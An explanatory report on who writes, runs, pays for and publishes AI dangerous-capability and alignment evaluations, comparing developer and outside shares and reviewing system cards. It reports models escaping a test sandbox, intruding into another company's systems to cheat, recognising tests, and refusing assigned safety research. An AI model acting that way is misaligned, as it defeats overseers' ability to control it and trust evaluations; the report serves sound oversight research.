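# Who writes and runs the main AI safety and hazardous-capability evaluations

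## What is a hazardous-capability evaluation, and who counts as its author?

A hazardous-capability evaluation, more often called a dangerous-capability evaluation, tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Typical tests measure how well a model can troubleshoot work with a dangerous virus, break into a computer network, or carry out a long task without supervision. AI companies run these tests before releasing a new model. A small number of nonprofits, contractors, university groups and government institutes also run them.

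SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, gives an idea of what counts as severe harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, which matters for test design because a model that recites a textbook adds little danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, similarly defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. Novices and state laboratories face different obstacles, so a skill that greatly helps one can be of little use to the other.

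An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, distinguishes alignment tests from capability tests, which measure what a model can do. Alignment tests have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance, which the institute considers a much harder scientific problem.

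Hazardous capability and misalignment can occur separately, since a model may obediently help a criminal, or break a rule in a harmless attempt to be useful. They occurred together in an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal cybersecurity test found a way out of their isolated environment, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. The models needed capability to get out, and their use of it to cheat was a failure of alignment.

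Most of the testing covers four areas: biology and chemistry, cyberattack, autonomy (whether a model can act for long stretches without human help) and alignment. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses slightly different categories. Its four mandatory risks, as listed in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people.

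### What the tests look like

The cheapest format is a question set, in which specialists write questions, the model answers them, and software scores the answers. Multiple-choice answers are trivial to score. Open-ended questions reveal more, but they need a rubric, a list of what a good answer must contain, which a second AI model applies. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes calibrating these automatic graders against human experts. It also warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, because they don't reflect how people use models.

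Agent tasks give the model tools and let it act. The evaluator wraps the model in scaffolding, software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. A common form in cybersecurity is "capture the flag", in which the model passes if it finds a string of text hidden in a target computer. A cyber range is a larger version, in which the model attempts an attack of many steps on a simulated network. Evaluators also use agent tasks to measure autonomy, often as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time.

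In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get something harmful out of a model. UK AISI's testers either work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. This gives a concrete feel for what a model will do, but testers usually try each scenario only once. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes the more basic objection that red-team exercises tend to stop once harmful text appears, and that their reports rarely cover what the same people could have done with a search engine.

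Uplift studies address that question by giving one group of people a model and another group ordinary tools, then comparing how well they do. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three of the model group. A separate trial put 153 people in a real laboratory and found that models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed the multistage work. Differences in the models and participants may account for some of the gap between these results, but much of it probably comes from what each research team counted as success, a written plan in the first study and finished bench work in the second.

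Alignment tests mostly use staged situations. Researchers give a model a goal, some tools and perhaps some sensitive information, then introduce a conflict, such as an instruction that contradicts the goal or news that someone plans to shut the model down. Models often identify these situations as likely tests. If a model behaves well for that reason, the result doesn't show how it would behave otherwise.

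In every format, the result depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. With too little elicitation, the test understates what a determined attacker could do with the model. The test can also overstate the model's ability if the evaluator tunes the prompts on the same tasks used for the score. UK AISI's 2024 plan had three levels of effort, from automated tests that take a few days to red teaming and uplift studies that take several weeks. So two competent teams can run the same test on the same model and report different results, which is one reason to distinguish a test's author from whoever runs it.

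### Five roles behind one number

An evaluation's author is whoever designed its tasks and scoring. Its runner is whoever applied the test to a given model and recorded the result. The other roles are funding the work, supplying the model, and publishing. One organization can hold all five roles, or they can be divided among as many as five.

In an invented example, biologists at a university use a foundation grant to write and publish 300 questions about fixing failed virology experiments. A developer tests an unreleased model on the questions, and it gets 71% right, compared with an average of 60% for human experts. The developer then hires a contractor to check the work. The contractor regrades a sample of answers and finds the grading sound, then reruns the test with better prompts, and the model scores 78%. Finally, the developer releases the model with a system card, the document in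 which a developer reports its tests and safeguards (also called a model card or model report). In it, the developer reports the 71% score and says that an outside expert confirmed the grading.

| Role | Who holds it in the invented example | What the holder decides |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The university | Questions, right answers, scoring |
| Runner | The developer; the contractor for the rerun | Prompts, tools, number of attempts |
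| Payer | The foundation for the writing, the developer for the rest | Whether the work happens, and whether it happens again |
| Supplier of the model | The developer | Which version, with which safeguards, for how long |
| Publisher | The developer | Which figures the public sees |

Every statement in that card is true, but the developer chose the conditions of the main run and left out the higher score. A reader who notices the university's name and the outside expert could easily mistake the result for an independent one. Even if the university wrote an excellent test, its quality doesn't show how hard the developer tried when running it.

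Real cases divide the work in odder ways. UK AISI tested three of Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot, to see whether they would sabotage safety research. Anthropic supplied the models and had also written Petri, the open-source testing tool on which the institute built its own, more realistic simulation of a coding agent inside an AI company. The institute ran the tests and published the results. It found no sabotage, though two of the models often refused to do the safety research at all. In a sense, Anthropic wrote part of its own test, but this seems a mild dependence because anyone can inspect Petri and the institute built the simulation itself. A bigger limitation is that the models, when asked, could still tell the safety scenarios from ordinary work.

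Several bodies can share authorship of an evaluation, and one that contributes only content, such as tasks and languages, is a co-author at most. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish authority over content from authority over the framework, which covers what counts as harm, which scoring applies and how to analyse the results.

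They also looked at twelve African evaluation projects. Designers who did not control the computing power, money and model access their test needed never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and they selected projects partly for being well documented. Still, the mechanism is fairly clear, because designers who cannot run their own test depend on someone else's willingness to run it.

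How much the supplier matters depends on whether the model is open-weight or closed. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and test it without asking, but a closed model is reachable only through its developer, who can set conditions. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that leading developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. The writers work for evaluation organisations and have an interest in change, but their list is close to the table above, with the developer in most of the rows.

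### First-party, third-party and the hired contractor

In a first-party evaluation, a developer tests its own model, whoever wrote the test. In a third-party evaluation, an outside body runs the test, with or without the developer's cooperation. In the invented example, the 71% is a first-party result from a university's test, and the 78% is a third-party result that is never made public.

A contractor hired by the developer is hard to classify because it is a separate organisation with its own staff and perhaps its own methods, but the developer picked it, paid it and published its findings. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, call "independent, third-party evaluation" a cornerstone of AI accountability. A hired contractor is plainly outside the company but may not be independent. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the extent to which "third-party evaluators were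 involved", but the law's list of definitions doesn't include the term, so a hired contractor would presumably count.

Kalkar and colleagues see a conflict of interest whenever the developer commissions and pays for an evaluation. The findings can still be useful, and they are sometimes unflattering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined Claude 4.6. The model's outputs mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo decided its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of alignment. The source for this unfavorable conclusion is a document by Anthropic, the model's developer. This is only one case, and outsiders cannot count the findings that developers have kept private.

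The pool of outside testers is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names four specialised private evaluators: METR (best known for tests of autonomy), Apollo Research, SecureBio (biology) and Irregular (cybersecurity). It also names two government bodies, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the standards agency NIST and succeeded the US AI Safety Institute.

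### Why developers publish system cards

At first, developers published safety documents voluntarily and unevenly. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, several companies had yet to release any safety framework (a published plan for managing severe risks), companies provided model cards inconsistently, and many omitted safety evaluations entirely. California's legislature gave similar reasons for SB 53, which became law in September 2025. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must now publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the part outsiders played by the time they deploy a new frontier model. They can do this in a system card.

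The developer still writes the card. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it has to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require anyone outside the company to run a test.

Other governments have added reasons to publish. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois have passed their own transparency laws, and Illinois will require an annual outside audit from 2028. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. Providers can show compliance by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that regulators presume signatories to be compliant, which is a strong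 reason to sign. Signatories send a model report to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary. They also agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models.

### Who should write the tests?

None of these rules settles who ought to design the tests in the first place. The fullest treatment of that question is a memo from Oxford, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*. It describes four ways to develop an evaluation:

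- A government institute writes it alone. This gives independence from companies, tight security and access to classified information, at high cost and with little benefit to other evaluators.
- A government institute writes it jointly with hired experts. The state gains specialised knowledge and keeps oversight, but coordination takes time and money.
- Outside groups write it on grants. More groups learn the craft, try experimental methods and replicate each other's work, while quality control and public accountability weaken.
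- The AI company writes it. The company has the expertise and the model, and it works cheaply. It also gains from a favourable result.

The case for companies is mostly practical, since they hold the unreleased models, the computing power and the internal logs. CSIS observes that most cutting-edge safety research happens inside them or in direct collaboration with them. The strongest argument for governments is secrecy. A test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon may draw on classified knowledge of real pathogens, and most private groups cannot work with such material at scale. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against applying this argument too broadly, because much biological testing concerns ordinary skills, such as troubleshooting an experiment, and needs no clearance.

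Companies have the most obvious conflict of interest, but outside groups have one too if they need further contracts from the firms they assess. The third option does not fully avoid this problem, since the memo allows grants from AI companies alongside public and charitable money.

The memo proposes first identifying who is able to write a given test, then who among them is quick and independent enough for the risk at stake. If a capable developer's interests differ from the public's, a company-written test is easier to accept when a public body would soon notice that it did not work. On this reasoning, government bodies should write the bioweapon-instruction test themselves. For uplift studies with unclassified biology, and for cyber-misuse tests that need only ordinary access to a model, the memo suggests that governments fund several outside groups and possibly also require companies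 to write checkable tests. Its fifteen authors include staff of Apollo Research, SecureBio and UK AISI, all of which stand to receive some of that work. The reasoning holds up regardless of who wrote it, but the memo's enthusiasm for funding outside groups warrants slightly more skepticism.

Assigning authorship is also harder than choosing from a list of four options. Some tests work on any model, so a university can write one without access to the models it will be used on. Others require trial and error with a particular model to find the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability. An outsider needs nearly as much access to write such a test as to run it, and for a closed model only the developer can grant that access.

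## What share of the published evidence comes from developers testing their own models?

In the most direct count so far, 68% of the evaluations in public system cards for leading models were internal. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study listed at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, mapped 519 evaluations from 75 cards, tracing each to the organisation behind it and then to that organisation's funders. An average card had nearly five internal evaluations and just over two outside ones. One would expect most published tests of closed models to be internal, because developers control access to those models.

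The researchers call the layer of outside evaluators thin. The same evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Outsiders with no financial tie to the developer must therefore account for less than 32% of this evidence, but the published totals don't show how much less.

Short testing windows probably help keep the amount of published outside testing small. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators still get days rather than weeks with a model. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This limits how many tests outsiders can finish, while the developer's own staff have had the model since training.

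Outside evaluators get their money largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The ICML researchers found significantly more concentration than there would be if evaluators drew their funders at random. This is not very surprising in such a specialised field, and it doesn't show that any funder influenced a result. The practical danger is that several evaluators depend on the same few funding decisions. If one large funder changed its priorities, the share of outside evaluations in the next year's system cards could fall even if no developer changed its behaviour. The researchers could map only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so the network may include more developer money than they found.

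### What "internal" might mean

The study's abstract gives these totals but not the coding rules or a breakdown by developer or area of risk. The rules matter because the abstract uses the word "evaluator", which could reasonably mean either the developer or the university when a developer runs a university's test on its own model.

If "evaluator" means whoever ran the test, developers ran 68% of the evaluations and wrote fewer, since they often use other people's tests. If outsiders wrote a third of the tests that developers ran, developers would have written about 45% of the total. If "evaluator" means whoever wrote the test, developers wrote 68% of the evaluations and almost certainly ran more, because they would also have run many of the tests that outsiders wrote. If they ran half of the remaining 166, they would have run 84% of the total.

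Developers rarely seem to write a test and leave all the running to someone else. So on either reading, they probably ran at least two-thirds of the evaluations in their own cards. The 68% figure can't support a much stronger claim.

The developers' share of dangerous-capability tests alone could be lower than 68%. System cards also report on alignment, bias and ordinary usefulness, and the 519 may include all of these. Specialised outside evaluators such as SecureBio and Irregular work mostly on hazards, and few developers would hire a contractor to test ordinary skills such as translation. A breakdown by area of risk would show whether the share is lower.

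It is also unclear what was counted as one evaluation. An average of seven per card is modest, which suggests either that many cards are short or that the researchers grouped related tests together. The count gives the same weight to a multiple-choice quiz that takes an afternoon and a laboratory trial that takes months. It also gives more weight to developers that publish many cards. If one prolific company relied heavily on outside evaluators and five smaller ones used none, the average could look respectable even though most companies had no outside check.

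The biggest limitation is the choice of documents, since outsiders publish many results that never appear in a system card. Adding just 187 outside evaluations would bring the developers' 353 down to half of the total, and the Belfer Center at Harvard has counted 449 outside reports. Those reports can't simply be added to the evaluation count, because a report may contain several evaluations or no comparable ones, and some of the same work may already appear in the cards. Developers also publish their own tests in blog posts and research papers, and including those would raise the developers' share.

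The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 AI agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks), found only four with a system card specific to the agent, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Leon Staufer, who led the update, says that many developers report on the underlying language model but disclose little about the agent built on it. A count based on system cards would therefore leave out the other 26 agents, although the lack of published tests is arguably the more worrying result.

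### Ten tests, five shares

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on what one counts. Three companies each release a model, and ten tests of these models are public. The companies behind models A and B publish system cards. The company behind model C publishes no tests, but its model is open-weight, so two outside groups test it and each writes a report.

| Model | Tests | Authors | Runners | Where the results appear |
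|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Developer 2, university 2, government institute 1 | Developer 4, government institute 1 | Developer's system card |
| B | 3 | Developer 1, university 2 | Developer 3 | Developer's system card |
| C | 2 | Nonprofit 1, university 1 | Nonprofit 1, university 1 | Two outside reports |

From the same ten tests one can get at least five different developer shares:

| What one counts | Developer share |
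|---|---|
| Tests, by author | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Tests, by runner | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Tests in system cards, by runner | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Reports, by publisher | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Models that only their developer tested | 1 of 3 (33%) |

All five are correct. A company that wanted to look open to scrutiny could truthfully say that outsiders wrote 70% of the tests, and a critic could reply that developers ran 88% of the tests in system cards. Who ran a test matters most for judging whether to trust its result, because the runner sets the test conditions. The count by model is also useful because it shows that model B has no outside evidence, which the average share by runner doesn't show.

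Now suppose the university that tested model C runs the same test on 49 more models and posts the scores as a leaderboard. Developers still ran seven of the results, but the total has grown from ten to 59, so their share falls from 70% to 12% with no new evidence about models A and B.

### Where outsiders supply nine results in ten

Something close to this has happened with ordinary benchmarks, the standardised question sets and tasks that researchers use to compare models. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a large collection of published scores that they built from leaderboards, evaluation software and contributions by other researchers. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The online version lists 134,652 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, of which 92% are third-party and 8% first-party, as EvalEval's *A reporting layer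 over evaluation infrastructure* records. (EvalEval is the research coalition behind the project.)

Developers account for 68% of the evaluations in one count and 8% in another because the two counts measure almost entirely different things. Anyone with a modest budget can download a public benchmark and run it on hundreds of models. For MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the collection has scores for 401 models, and for 383 of them the scores come only from third parties. Even for a model as prominent as OpenAI's GPT-5, 186 of the 213 results it had in June came from others and 27 from OpenAI.

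Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent-task benchmarks. But the collection draws on tests that outsiders can run on models they can access. A restricted bioweapon test or a trial of an unreleased model would not normally appear on a leaderboard. A high share of outside results on public safety benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about who tests for the most severe harms. The labels also rely on evaluators' own descriptions, in the underlying records, of their relationship to the developer.

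The collection is more useful for showing how rarely tests are repeated. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, so most of the 92% is outside evidence with no developer's figure to compare it with. When several organisations had reported scores for the same measurement, the scores often disagreed. Of 181 such groups of scores, 94 had a spread above the researchers' 5% threshold.

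Differences in set-up probably explain much of this. On MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, published scores for GPT-5 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and few sources disclose enough for a reader to find out why. The researchers looked at 180 pairings that had both a developer's result and an outsider's, and checked whether each source disclosed basic settings such as the limit on the length of the model's answer. Outsiders disclosed only 16.6% of these settings on average, but developers disclosed none, which made developers' scores even harder to reproduce.

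### Counting by author

The closest thing to a large count of who writes evaluations is a study of the benchmarks that companies advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Industry employed 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, universities 39.0% and nonprofits 10.1%. Among the benchmarks new in 2025 that Western developers highlighted, the industry share was 64.5%.

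That last figure is close to the 68% only by coincidence and does not confirm it. Baack and his co-authors counted people, so a benchmark with fifty authors has ten times the weight of one with five. "Industry" also includes companies unconnected to the model being tested. If Google staff write a benchmark and Anthropic runs it on Claude, the authors count as industry even though Anthropic did not write the test.

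The researchers also left out system cards, because they wanted to study how companies present models to the general public. The most popular benchmarks in their data test mathematics, reasoning and coding. Only 0.4% of the authors were government staff, a sign that this material differs greatly from hazard testing, where two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, are among the main outside testers.

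One of their findings probably does carry over. Of the benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one model release. Developers evidently choose from many benchmarks, and that choice gives them some control over the evidence even when outsiders wrote every test. A company can run ten university-written tests and announce only its four best results. Classifying that evidence by who wrote the tests would make it look wholly independent, even though the company chose which tests to run and which results to publish.

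### The comparison with social-impact testing

Researchers have compared developers' reports with outsiders' in much more detail for social impacts, such as bias, privacy and effects on the environment. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. The abstract describes all 248 as third-party, but the full breakdown is 211 wholly third-party sources, 17 wholly first-party ones, and 20 in which developers report on both their own models and other companies'. Of all 434 documents, 203 (47%) contain only developers' results on their own models, and the other 231 (53%) contain at least some third-party results.

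Third-party evaluations are much more detailed than developers' release reports. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A report got 0 for not mentioning the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. In a statistical model, third-party evaluations scored higher on all seven subjects.

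Some of that gap comes from how the study selected the two groups. The researchers searched for outside papers on the seven subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, whereas they included a developer's report because the developer had released a model. A paper about bias will naturally cover bias in more detail than a general release report. The scores also measure how fully people reported their tests, not how good the tests were. Still, an average below 1 means developers commonly said nothing, or nothing specific, about matters they were well placed to examine.

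Outsiders and developers also focused on different subjects. Outsiders did the most thorough work on bias, harmful content and unequal performance across groups of people. Developers gave relatively steady attention to sensitive content such as hate speech, which interviewees linked to companies' fear for their reputations. Outsiders can do little on some subjects without the developer's help, because only the company knows what it spent, where its training data came from and how it treated the workers who labelled that data. Just 8% of release reports mentioned such labour. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so companies are choosing to leave out at least some of this information. One interviewee at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation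 forces us".

A company's social-impact score is also a poor guide to how thoroughly it reports on hazards. Anthropic covers dangerous capabilities at length in its system cards, but it averaged 0.51 on social impacts, well below Meta's 1.18.

Outsiders may play a smaller part in hazard testing. An academic can study bias with a public chatbot and a good set of prompts, but a test for help with biological weapons may need a version of the model without its safeguards, specialists to grade the answers, and secure handling of the results. The third-party side of the researchers' comparison also leaves out cooperative evaluations by UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, the organisations that matter most for dangerous capabilities, because those reports deal with other subjects, such as biosecurity.

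The division of labour does seem to carry over. Outsiders can examine a released model as thoroughly as their budgets allow, but only the developer can report how the model behaved during training or what it could do before it had safeguards. More outside reports would not supply that information.

### The share still uncounted

None of these counts gives the proportion of all published dangerous-capability evaluations, in system cards and elsewhere, that developers ran on their own models. That figure would answer the question most directly for severe harms.

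Calculating this share would require a list with one row for each test of each model version. Each row would record the risk area, the date, whether the model's safeguards were on, who wrote, ran and paid for the test, and who published the result. A result that appears in both a system card and an outsider's report should count once. The list would need a firm rule for what counts as one evaluation, so that a suite of twenty quizzes doesn't outweigh a single laboratory trial just because of how the developer laid out its card. It would also have to include Chinese developers, whose disclosures other researchers have counted separately.

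Much of the data needed already exists. The ICML researchers have mapped 75 cards. The software behind *Evaluation Cards* has a field for whether a result is first-party, third-party or collaborative, and it can match different names for the same model. The summaries that SB 53 requires should help show where outsiders took part. The payer column would probably be the hardest to fill, since evaluators and funders disclose only some of their arrangements. Authorship could also be hard to determine when a card credits an unnamed "external partner".

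The overall figure would probably be below 68%, because it would include the outside reports missing from system cards. A separate figure for tests done before release would be more useful, since a company has those results when it decides whether to release a model. Outsiders can test a model before release only if the developer gives them access, so the developers' share of these tests is likely to be higher than their share of the record as a whole.

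## How do developers test their own models, and what do their reports show?

A developer starts from its own safety framework, which names the risks it will track and the level of ability at which it will add safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three tracked risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. For each risk, OpenAI decides whether the model has reached the High level or the more dangerous Critical level. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the policy's chemical and biological levels as CB-1, for abilities relevant to making known weapons, and CB-2, for abilities relevant to making new ones.

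A developer may test for a risk that isn't on its list, but the score won't trigger a formal decision. Harmful manipulation is one of the four mandatory risks in the EU's Code of Practice, but it isn't one of the three on OpenAI's list. Anthropic tested how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation, but it reported the result separately from its threshold decisions.

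### From a list of risks to a decision

Developers borrow many of their tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) covers the reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports contained twelve chemical and biological benchmarks, counting variants separately. Outsiders helped write all twelve, and developers co-wrote four. Even good tests become less useful as models improve. In April 2026 SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat every expert human score on its question sets, so a higher score on the same questions would reveal little. OpenAI has changed its biology tests considerably. In December 2025 it listed four for its GPT-5.2-Codex model, all on troubleshooting or laboratory protocols. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026),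 published ten months later for a life-sciences model, lists eight. Half of them concern harder problems in molecular biology, such as predicting how well variants of a virus's shell will package DNA.

Developers then try to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Safeguards matter a great deal here because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. Anthropic therefore uses Mythos for its cybersecurity scores. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Mythos 5.2 at 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and a specialised OpenAI model at 61%. According to a footnote, the two labs' scores are based on different tasks, so the 15-point gap is weak evidence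 that one model is better.

Developers need a comparison with people to interpret a model's score. The simplest method is to give specialists the same questions. Models now often beat the specialists, so Anthropic relies on exercises in which people work with the model on an open-ended problem. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the system card for both models, quotes the results of one such exercise. Participants worked on a scenario involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their reports.

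Mythos 5.2 looked useful by some measures. Graders estimated that people without it would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Both results are opinions, and a control group working without the model would give firmer evidence. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

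Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but calls the general method "a function of vibes", and asks how high a score would have had to be to change the decision. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on the previous version, Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's CB-2 decision depended mostly on the model's failures in human red-teaming, such as poor strategic judgement. Human exercises probably resemble the real threat more closely than a quiz, but they are slow and expensive, and an outsider can hardly repeat one from a written summary.

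OpenAI reversed the burden of proof in its most prominent decision of 2026. In August it announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an upcoming model, Astra. GPT-6 Astra was released in September and was the first model that OpenAI (2026) rated Critical for cybersecurity. Weak evidence leads to more safeguards when a company acts because it can't rule out a danger, but a poorly run exercise could lead to fewer when a company holds off because a model has shown disqualifying weaknesses, as Anthropic did with CB-2.

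Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel weapons. Revising a threshold is sensible when the old wording turns out to be vague, but it makes a company's decisions harder to compare over time.

The research threshold has caused the most trouble. In September Anthropic reported that, by its internal measures, AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of development. In early November the evaluator METR estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 still placed the model below the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. One day after publishing that card, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Someone who read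 only the card would probably have misjudged where the company stood.

Developers also sometimes revise their reports after publication. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in June, and two days later added a note crediting the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) with a contribution to the virology test. The correction is small, but anyone who had counted authors from the first version would have missed one. OpenAI added results from updated alignment tests to the GPT-6 Astra card nearly three weeks after release.

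### What insiders have

Developers can test a model while it is still changing. OpenAI's August warning was about a model not yet available to the public and was based on results from the previous few days. Developers can also study the training itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming" during training, which is roughly a model's reasoning about how people will score it. Another section forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from OpenAI's own use of Codex, its coding agent. An outsider could design either study, but only OpenAI has the data to run it.

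Developers can also train a version of a model that doesn't refuse. For the influence-operation test, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training. This matters because attackers look for ways around refusals, and a test that stops at the first refusal measures the safeguard rather than the model's ability. An outsider with the ordinary product would have to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards, and could not be sure how much the jailbreak itself had reduced the model's ability. Developers sometimes give outsiders access to such variants, on terms the developers set.

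Large computing budgets also help developers test their own models. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 long cyber tasks ten times each, and each attempt produces five million tokens, the fragments of text that companies charge for. At the $40 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2's output, those ten billion tokens would cost an outsider $400,000, not including the cost of checking the results. Anthropic would pay only for the computing. More attempts and longer runs tend to raise scores, so an outsider on a small budget may well understate what the model can do.

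Developers may not use their advantages fully. A company close to a launch has little commercial reason to spend another month looking for abilities that would delay the launch. Outside evaluators have weaker tools but often a stronger motive to find such abilities.

### Two current models, test by test

Developers and outside groups shared the work of evaluating GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out eight days earlier. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three biology tests that were new to him. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides an outside assessment of the same model. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 describes the expert exercise above and includes a report by METR on the model's capabilities.

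| Model | Test | Author | Runner | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Bio-Probe: predicting which hypotheses an experiment will support | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | EUREKA-Bench: inventing methods for computational biology | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulated laboratory automation | Sequitur Research | Probably Sequitur Research | OpenAI |
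| GPT-6.2 Astra | Biology benchmarks | SecureBio | SecureBio | SecureBio |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests for help in evading screening | SecureBio | SecureBio | SecureBio |
| Mythos 5.2 | Expert exercise on phages and rare earths | Probably Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.2 | Capability assessment | METR | METR | Anthropic, in its card |

These are a small part of the testing on either model, so the proportions mean little and the individual rows are more informative. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. One strength of the test is that the model is unlikely to have memorised the results, because they are private. However, this also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test, and the sample is small.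 The academics supplied content and OpenAI decided what to measure, so OpenAI counts as the author.

In EUREKA-Bench, the model must develop a new method for a prediction task, such as one on protein stability or on how viruses interact with the bacteria they infect. OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately, reasoning that scientific creativity could open routes to harm that are hard to anticipate. In Sequitur's test, the model modifies the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms in a simulated laboratory, then designs a way to check its work.

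All three are exploratory, and none measures weapon-making directly. In the card, OpenAI judges how far skill with a harmless organism carries over to a dangerous one. The company could hire outside experts to write the tests and still have the final say on this point.

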